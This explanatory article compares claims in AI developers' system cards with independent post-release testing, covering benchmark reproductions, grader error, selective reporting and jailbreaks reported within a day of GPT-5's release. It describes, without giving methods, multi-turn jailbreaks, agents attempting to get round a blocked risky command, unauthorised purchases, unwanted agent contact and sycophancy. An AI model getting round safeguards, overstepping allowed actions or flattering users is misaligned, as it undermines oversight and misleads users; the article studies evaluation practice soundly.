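# Independent tests of AI models after release, compared with their system cards

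## System cards and the kinds of claims they make

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about one of its own models. It explains how the developer tested the model, what problems came up, what safeguards are in place and why the developer judged the model fit to release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its card for the GPT-5.6 models as a report of its work "to understand and mitigate GPT-5.6's safety risks before deployment". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes system cards.

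Once a model is released, people outside the company can test it and compare their results with its system card. The results sometimes conflict with the card, but some of these conflicts are only apparent, because the outsiders tested a different version of the model or because the developer claimed less than a quick reading of the card suggests.

System cards grew out of the model card, a short document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 to accompany a trained model and describe its intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, traces the change through release documents from four developers. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 card relied mostly on examples of risky output and descriptions of fixes, some of which OpenAI conceded were brittle. OpenAI added risk scores by category with GPT-4o. Anthropic's 124-page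 Claude 4 card came close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers rarely call the cards safety cases, but Samadi argues that readers encounter them that way in practice, since each has to support a decision to release a model.

The main examples here are OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026. Each appeared on the day its model was released, which is usual. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a card before general release and promised an updated one at release.

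Cards also change after publication. OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, more than eight months after launch, and revised Astra's health scores on 22 September after finding that it had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. The corrections included the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark. Anyone comparing a result with a card therefore has to say which version they mean.

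### Outside testing before and after release

Developers often invite outsiders to test a model before release as well. Much of this work is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail to find weaknesses. For GPT-5, OpenAI counted more than 400 external testers and experts and over 5,000 hours of work. Two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI changed some of its safeguards in response before launch, so some of the findings were out of date by the time the public could use the model.

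Invited testers can see things that customers cannot. Four private red-teaming companies tested Astra through an interface that showed at which stage the safeguards had blocked a request. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days of testing. On two of them, it could read a near-final Astra's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But the developer sets the timetable for invited testers, and readers of the card get the developer's summary of the results.

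A post-release check is a test by someone outside the developer, run or published at or after launch, whose result can be compared with a claim in the system card. The tester has the same access as any customer, chooses what to test, and publishes the result without waiting for the developer. But a tester with this access cannot turn off the filters or read the raw chain of thought, and may be unable to tell whether a bad answer came from the model or from other parts of the system.

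### Checkpoint, programmers' model, consumer product

In a test, a name like "GPT-5" or "Astra" can refer to at least three things. One is a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. Another is the model that programmers reach through the API, the interface for connecting software to it. The third is the consumer product, such as ChatGPT, with its filters and standing instructions. A model's configuration is everything around it that affects its output: the system prompt (instructions the user does not see), tools, reasoning effort, filters, and any fallback model that takes over some requests.

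OpenAI used all three in the GPT-5 card. It tested a near-final checkpoint for deception, and it divided its red-teaming between an internal platform, the API's safeguards and ChatGPT. It ran its tests for severe risks at a higher verbosity than the API then offered. In ChatGPT, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question, and smaller versions took over once a user reached the usage limit. Anyone who tested "GPT-5" through ChatGPT in August 2025 could therefore have been scoring several models together.

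The developer also varies the model's configuration within a card. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, to match most everyday use, and capability tests at the highest, to measure the most the model could do. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.5 card that, unless otherwise noted, results come from offline tests, which use prepared material rather than live traffic.

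One of Astra's tests shows how much configuration can matter. OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated offices and measured how often unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases occurred. Without a policy telling the model when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra, a more than fivefold difference. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a less than threefold difference. Both comparisons are correct, but an outsider who tested only the product would have good reason to think the first one was inflated.

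Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products. According to its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 is for general use, and its safeguards pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who asks Fable 5 about computer security may therefore be evaluating answers from Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of approved users. The arrangement continues with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models.

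### Five kinds of claim

The claims in a system card fall into five kinds, and different evidence counts against each: a measured rate, a comparison with an earlier model, a report that testers failed to find something, a conclusion that the model is safe enough to release, and the omission of a topic.

Measured rates are the easiest claims to test, at least in principle. OpenAI reports that Astra received "34 severity-3-or-higher flags (0.063%)" on 54,218 coding tasks. OpenAI staff had originally given these tasks to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra write a new one, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A grader, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, then scored the new turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly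 object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

To contradict this rate, an outsider would have to run similar tasks with a similar grader and get a figure too different for chance to explain. Ten flags in 1,000 tasks would be enough, but one would not, because at OpenAI's rate a batch of that size has nearly an even chance of producing at least one. A higher rate on a different sort of work, such as customers' code, would show where the figure stops applying. OpenAI already warns that this test is more relevant to its internal use of Astra than to public use. A screenshot of one alarming session would not change the figure. No outsider could repeat this test exactly, because the grader read Astra's chain of thought.

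Two tests can disagree simply because graders make mistakes. OpenAI used a model with web access to count factual errors in GPT-5's answers, and human checkers agreed with this grading model on 75% of claims. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grading model tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. That may well be right, but a gap of a few points between a system card and an outside test could still be due to different graders.

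A comparison with an earlier model is a different sort of claim, because it can be true even when the new model does badly. For example, OpenAI writes in the Astra card that "Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol". To contradict this, someone would have to run both models on the same questions, at the same settings, and find that Astra makes at least as many errors. The choice of questions matters a good deal. OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by one of its earlier models. The set therefore leans towards questions those models got wrong, which could make the improvement look larger than it would on an ordinary sample.

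More often, an outside test will qualify a system card's comparison of two models by finding a larger or smaller gap between them. The gap can vary even within a single card. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% smaller for GPT-5's reasoning model than for its predecessor, o3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the hallucination rate without web access was only about 13% lower (0.40, compared with 0.46). An outside test that used short questions and found a small gain would therefore be consistent with both results.

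The older model's score can also change. In one test of Astra, a second AI model blocks a risky command and tells the model being tested not to try anything similar. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs. Nineteen days later, on a slightly updated version of the test, the figure was 7.3%.

Astra made no such attempts, which is an example of the third kind of claim, that testers looked for something and did not find it. Such a result does not show that the behavior never happens. If 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A single counterexample would refute a claim that the behavior never happens, but not a claim that it is rare or that testers saw none. OpenAI likewise cautions that an absence of failures in these tests does not establish that Astra will respect every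 restriction elsewhere.

The best-known claims of this kind concern jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Four private companies red-teamed Astra, and OpenAI writes of their tests, "No jailbreaks that met these criteria were identified". This claim depends heavily on the criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then assessed how far the jailbreak degraded the model's ability to do the task. In the same card, OpenAI reports that it found new jailbreaks in its own searches, where it had the advantage of seeing the chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. These jailbreaks drew out help with developing exploits, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place.

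Only evidence that one of the four companies found a qualifying jailbreak during the testing would strictly contradict the claim. A qualifying jailbreak found after launch limits what readers can conclude from the claim, because it shows that the search missed something or that the safeguards have since changed. Such a finding can still be important, since most readers care more about whether the safeguards hold than about what four companies found in a fixed period. A trick that yields one mildly forbidden answer, or that leaves the model too confused to be useful, doesn't meet the criteria and so doesn't affect the claim. The same distinctions apply to the bypasses that outsiders reported soon after GPT-5's launch, and to Anthropic's claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak (a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) in Claude Fable 5.

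The fourth kind of claim is that a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch", based on advice from an internal safety group and a fuller, unpublished report. This is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and no single measurement can settle it. OpenAI's discussion of biological weapons gives some idea of what evidence would undermine the judgement. OpenAI is less worried about one answer getting past one layer of defence, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. One forbidden answer therefore does not undermine the conclusion. A weakness in one layer would qualify it, particularly if OpenAI had relied on that layer. To contradict it, outsiders would have to show something like sustained, usable help towards one of the severe harms that the safeguards are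 meant to prevent, with all the safeguards switched on.

Evidence that a model is more capable than the developer's tests suggested may not count against the release, because the developer may have already assumed the higher capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model was highly capable in biology, but treated it as such and turned on the matching safeguards as a precaution. Samadi describes a similar decision by Anthropic, which applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold.

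The last kind of claim, hardly a claim at all, is a card's failure to mention a behaviour. The developer may never have tested for it, may have tested and found nothing, or may have found it and left it out. An outsider who later discovers the behaviour cannot tell which of these happened from the model's output alone. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when accuracy or their interests call for something else. The GPT-5 card has a section on sycophancy, with scores, but OpenAI's Astra card, as first published, has no heading for it among the sections on the model's behaviour. That omission does not show how sycophantic Astra is or whether OpenAI checked.

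Developers occasionally disclose a gap in their tests. OpenAI tested whether Astra makes unwanted contact with other AI agents, but notes that none of these tests captures contact between agents working for the same user in the same Codex session, "a behavior we noticed in internal testing". OpenAI published no rate for this behaviour, so an outside measurement would supply one but would have no published figure to contradict. If a card does not mention a behaviour at all, an outside discovery of it does not make anything in the card false, unless OpenAI or Anthropic has also claimed that the card is complete. OpenAI stated explicitly in its GPT-4 card that the card was not complete.

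## Re-running a developer's tests and explaining the differences

The simplest post-release check is to repeat a measurement the developer has published. This works best with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, because an outsider can give the released model the same questions and compare the scores. Matching scores give the developer's figure some support. If the scores differ, one may be wrong, or both may be right under different conditions.

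Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks on new models, made this comparison for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions written by PhD-level experts. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested among those released between 2023 and 2025. Seven of the developers had published their own scores, mostly in release papers, blog posts or model documentation. Mistral had not, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed.

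| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from its true value by chance. For a model that gets a share p of n independent questions right, it is about √(p(1 − p)/n). With 198 questions and a true score of 85%, it is 2.5 points. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is larger than about two standard errors. None of the eight gaps was that large. The largest, 2.8 points for Llama 4 Maverick, was exactly one standard error.

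Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. That seems fair for this benchmark, but the comparison would have missed exaggerations smaller than about 4 to 6 points. Six of the seven developers that reported their own scores had higher figures than Epoch AI did, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and so could developers choosing the settings that suit their models best.

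Taking one model per developer also left out at least one clear disagreement. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt or their temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

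### o3 and FrontierMath

The gap was much larger for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it claimed that the model had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rival models solved about 2%. OpenAI gave this figure in a launch broadcast, not a system card. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in the broadcast that the score depended on "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let the model do a great deal of computation on each problem. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025).

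Chance does not explain the difference. If OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed in late 2024, the standard error is about 3.2 points for its score of 25% and about 1.8 points for the later score of 10% on 290 problems. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 3.2² + 1.8², or about 3.7 points, so the 15-point gap is about four standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that big roughly once in 20,000 comparisons.

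Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page documenting the institute's testing methods, gives three possible explanations for the difference in results. OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), allowed more computation, or run the older set of problems.

The change of problems probably can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the larger set of 290 still included all 180, o3 would have scored 15.5% even if it failed the other 110. The institute's own limits may also have contributed to the gap. In November 2025 it allowed models ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per problem, because they were increasingly running out. o3 had taken the test under the old limit.

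There is better evidence that the model itself had changed. The nonprofit ARC Prize had tested the December preview on ARC-AGI-1, its benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores for the released o3 on the benchmark's semi-private tasks, with 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Seven of the 100 medium-effort tasks returned no result and counted as wrong, but seven correct answers would only have raised the score to 60%.

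OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not get as much computation as the preview used. The Decoder, a technology news site, added that the released model was smaller. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model directly on the puzzles, a difference that matters only for these puzzles.

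The outside score of 10% therefore shows that people who bought access to o3 in April could not expect the advertised performance under ordinary test conditions, but not that the December claim was false.

The case also raised a worry about who controls the test, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI withheld those 50 solutions so that it could test models on problems whose answers no developer had seen. A much lower score on those 50 than on comparable problems would suggest that access to the answers had helped. The drop from 25% to 10% can't show whether it did, because too many other things changed at once.

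### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The gap was even wider for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and the cause is much clearer. OpenAI claimed in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The model has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal. On launch day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

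The difference came from the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features of OpenAI's API. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

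ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, every score was between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the lowest came with reasoning effort set to none. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. On this benchmark, letting Astra keep its earlier reasoning mattered much more than letting it think longer at each step.

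Both scores are correct, and a programmer can use the same API features as the adapter. But comparing models is misleading when their scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

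OpenAI had earlier run Sol with retained reasoning and condensed context, and reported a score of 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In a rough comparison, Astra therefore leads Sol by about 62 points when both models use these memory features. It leads by about 55 points when neither does, and by 92 when only Astra does.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI's Sol result by saying that testers should not use software built to solve the benchmark. He accepts general API settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between developers, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses. This seems the right solution, since one is better for comparing models and the other for estimating what a customer can get from a given model.

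### Why two correct measurements can differ

In the o3 and Astra cases, the differences came largely from the checkpoint and the configuration. Outsiders can often find differences in configuration by changing the settings themselves. A different checkpoint is harder to detect, because two versions of a model can have the same name. ARC Prize had tested o3 before release, which is unusual, and it still relied on OpenAI to confirm what had changed. Developers are not always so open. According to Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Meta denied in 2025 that it had boosted its Llama 4 scores by testing an internal version, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

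Configuration matters most on long tasks where the model uses tools. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold alone shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and other issues from open-source software. An outside tester's scaffold may well be worse than the developer's. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models improved significantly when the institute upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, so any low scores it measured before then were partly due to its own setup.

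Results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also depend on who hosts the model. Epoch AI sent the same questions to several hosting companies and found that some returned empty or cut-off answers. One company did not receive the correct reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Hosts had more trouble with a newer model than with an established one, which is a problem for testers who want to publish soon after a launch.

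Safeguard settings can raise or lower an outside tester's score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent groups that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked or rerouted some of the test prompts. For the capability tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran the American models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off to measure the most they could do. Its scores for these models may therefore be higher than the public could obtain.

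Prompts are a smaller source of disagreement, at least for recent models on simple tests. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, average GPQA scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied just as much. The prompt mattered more when CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on mathematics problems. Scores were 5–10% lower without the developer's recommended prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level.

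A strict answer format can also make a model look worse than it is. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond should score about 25%, but Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% in Epoch AI's tests. The scoring software gave it no points for answers in the wrong format.

Scores can also differ because testers leave out different tasks. Some SWE-bench Verified tasks don't run reliably on every tester's computers, so OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI uses 484. Dropping a few tasks usually changes the score little. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 problem tasks would move GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, if a model solved every task except those 16, the difference would be 3.2 points.

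Missing answers can matter far more. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI-1, the model responded to only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, or about 30% of the full set. Neither figure is a good estimate of o3's ability, because the tasks it answered first tended to be easier. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. Hallucination benchmarks have a similar problem, because some divide by all questions and others only by those the model tried to answer.

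Sampling error affects every score, and running a test many times removes only part of it. Sixteen runs will average out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck of which 198 questions are in the test. When two testers use the same questions, that luck affects both scores in much the same way and mostly cancels out when the scores are compared. A small gap in the GPQA table could therefore be real even though it is within two standard errors. To find out, someone would have to compare the two sets of answers question by question.

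Readers can't estimate sampling error unless they know the number of questions. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that OpenAI's Astra card omits this number for the company's internal hallucination benchmark. A hallucination rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points if the test had 500 questions, but only 0.2 points if it had 10,000.

Finally, models and benchmarks both change after publication. In its system card for o3, OpenAI warned that its scores for older models such as o1 came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from those published at launch. Anyone who tests an old model today may run into the same problem. Benchmarks can change much more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the 10% that o3 scored in 2025 is not comparable with a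 score on the current version.

### How grader errors distort a rate

Simple arithmetic shows how far a grader's mistakes can move a measured rate. Suppose a grader is looking for failures, such as false statements or forbidden actions. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches. Its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it correctly passes. The rate that the tester observes is then:

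observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For example, suppose a model fails 2% of the time and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The grader catches 90% of the real failures, which adds 1.8 percentage points to the observed failure rate, and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable answers, which adds another 4.9. The observed rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and most of the flagged answers are acceptable. A second tester whose grader had the same sensitivity but 99% specificity would report 2.8% from the same answers.

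False alarms matter so much here because failures are rare, so nearly every answer is one the grader could wrongly flag. False alarms also make models look more alike than they are. If a second model failed 4% of the time, the first grader would report 8.4%, which is only a quarter higher than the first model's reported rate even though the second model fails twice as often. Testers who know their grader's error rates can correct for this by subtracting (1 − specificity) from the observed rate, then dividing by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). But to measure those error rates, they need people to check a sample of answers carefully, and people make mistakes too.

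Because of this arithmetic, a grader needs extremely high specificity to measure very rare events. OpenAI's grader flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 coding tasks for serious misbehaviour. Even if Astra had done nothing wrong, a grader with 99.9% specificity would produce about 54 false flags on that many tasks, on average, so OpenAI's grader must have been more specific than that on these tasks. An outsider with a less specific grader would probably report a higher rate because of extra false flags, even if Astra behaved the same way.

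Grading mistakes occur even where answers are simply right or wrong. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier and gave GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 credit for that problem. The tier has 48 private problems, so each is worth about 2 percentage points. A developer can also describe its grading wrongly. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had described a grading change to a benchmark called BenchCAD. The published scores came from runs without that change, so anyone who followed the original description would have graded answers differently from Anthropic.

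### Choosing which results to publish

Accurate scores can still mislead if someone has picked them because they look good. OpenAI says in its Astra launch post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any level of reasoning. This made little difference on ARC-AGI-3, since Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. But the best of several scores tends to be too high. If six settings were equally good and chance moved each score by about 2 points, the best of the six would on average be 2.5 points above the true value. An outsider who ran a single setting would usually get a lower score, even if everyone had been honest.

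Forlini compared archived copies of that launch post and found OpenAI had changed several figures within hours. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2% by the following evening. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a computer security test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it was considering reversing that change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. It also said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of the performance available to users.

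Reuel and Hardy suspected that OpenAI might have re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal, since the model, its settings and the grading are often still changing just before a launch. Not all the changes favoured OpenAI, since two Anthropic models' scores rose on a health benchmark. The archived copies can't show which explanation is right. Because the published figures changed, an outsider who measured a 4.2% hallucination rate on launch day could have appeared to contradict OpenAI that evening and to agree with it a day later.

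Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It first reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, but on CAISI's set it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Their GPQA scores were closer, at 90% and 96%.

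CAISI's finding counts against DeepSeek's general comparison with American models, but DeepSeek's individual scores could all still be correct. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop any after seeing that V4 Pro did well on them. A different set might still have produced a different lag.

Independent testers also have reasons to be selective about what they publish. A large gap between a developer's score and an independent one usually gets more news coverage than a match, so the best-known cases probably make mismatches look more common than they are. Many testers also take money or free computing from the companies they test. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, though Epoch signed no secrecy agreement and says it publishes every result. ARC Prize received credits from OpenAI for extra testing of o3, and says five AI companies sponsored the development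 of ARC-AGI-3. A policy of publishing every result helps, especially if the tester announces it before seeing the scores.

The scores that developers give for rival models deserve particular caution. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that only eight developers had re-run the rival models under one common setup. Twenty-two reports contained at least some comparison scores copied from elsewhere. In those cases, an outsider might reproduce the new model's score exactly and still find that its claimed lead over a competitor disappears when both are tested under the same conditions.

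### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

Many published scores come with too little information to reproduce them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a study of how organisations report test results, examined 5,079 scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark. Only 104, about 2%, came with the minimum details needed to reproduce the result. The problem also affects outside testing, since 383 of the 401 models in that collection had scores only from third parties.

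Outsiders lack the access they would need to reproduce some results in system cards, so more detail in the cards would not help. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods. Others need very large computing budgets, or configurations that Anthropic does not offer through its public API. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

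Private test questions are another obstacle. Developers and independent testers both keep some of their questions secret, partly so that the answers don't end up in training data. Anthropic requires Fable 5's users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private questions for this reason. Ownership of the questions can also limit testing. Epoch AI can publish FrontierMath scores for any model, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the commissioned problems to another tester.

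An outsider who can't repeat a developer's test can build a similar one. If the results agree, the developer's finding probably holds beyond the original questions, which an exact repeat couldn't show. If they disagree, the cause is hard to identify because the questions, the grader and the configuration may all differ. The developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by letting a trusted outsider run the original test on the original checkpoint. It could also publish a sample of the questions with the model's answers and the grader's decisions, so that others could at least check the grading.

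## Safeguard bypasses reported within hours or days of release

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Within a day, at least three security companies (NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX) said they had bypassed its safeguards and obtained instructions for building explosive devices, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

These reports contradicted the system card less than they appeared to, because OpenAI had reported only a low failure rate against known jailbreaks and rough parity with its earlier models. In its test, OpenAI added known jailbreaks to forbidden requests in four categories and had a grading model check the answers. GPT-5's reasoning model avoided unsafe output in 99.5% to 99.9% of tests, depending on the category, compared with 98.5% to 99.5% for o3. GPT-5's faster model scored 93.4% to 97.8%, about the same as GPT-4o's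 93.7% to 98.1%.

GPT-5's system card included a warning from Microsoft's red team, which tested the model before launch. The team found it highly resistant to generic jailbreaks in a single message, but found that attacks tailored over several messages "may occasionally succeed", although they took a lot of effort and mostly produced moderately harmful output. NeuralTrust succeeded in three messages and Tenable in four. Both did so within a day, so their attacks fit Microsoft's description except perhaps in the effort required.

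An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that the company was "continually improving safeguards" against jailbreaks, and did not dispute any of the bypasses. The spokesperson also pointed to the 5,000 hours of red-teaming reported in the system card. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from that figure without knowing how many attacks the testers tried and how many worked.

All three companies had a commercial interest in the results. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) describes NeuralTrust as a security startup and vendor. Tenable (2025) announced its bypass on its company blog, and SPLX ended its report by inviting readers to book a scan. Their findings may still be correct, but a vendor that failed to bypass GPT-5 would have had little reason to publish. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards and had worked with OpenAI on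 testing GPT-5, was more favourable. Its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that GPT-5's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were stronger than o3's.

### SPLX's scores for GPT-5 and GPT-4o

Of the three, only SPLX published a broad set of scores. For *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), the company ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on both GPT-5 and GPT-4o with no system prompt, with a basic safety prompt, and with a prompt strengthened by SPLX's own product. Higher scores are better.

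| Model | System prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o | None | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| GPT-5 | Strengthened | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o | Strengthened | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

GPT-4o had a better security score than GPT-5 in all three setups, although OpenAI had found GPT-5's faster model about as resistant to jailbreaks as GPT-4o. But SPLX used different attacks and counted different things as failures. Its security score covered leaks of sensitive data as well as jailbreaks. Its business alignment score covered behavior such as refusing tasks outside a company's field and not promoting its competitors. Without a system prompt, the model isn't told which company it is working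 for, so a score near zero in that category is weak evidence about its safety.

Some of the scores are also hard to explain. Adding a basic safety prompt lowered GPT-4o's security score from 82 to 52. With the strengthened prompt, GPT-5 improved in security and business alignment, but its overall score fell slightly. SPLX does not explain how it calculates the overall score or which GPT-5 model it tested. It describes the basic prompt in one place as OpenAI's and in another as minimal and generic. The results are weak evidence that GPT-4o was safer, but decent evidence that GPT-5's safety depended heavily on the system prompt, which matters to programmers who use the API without one.

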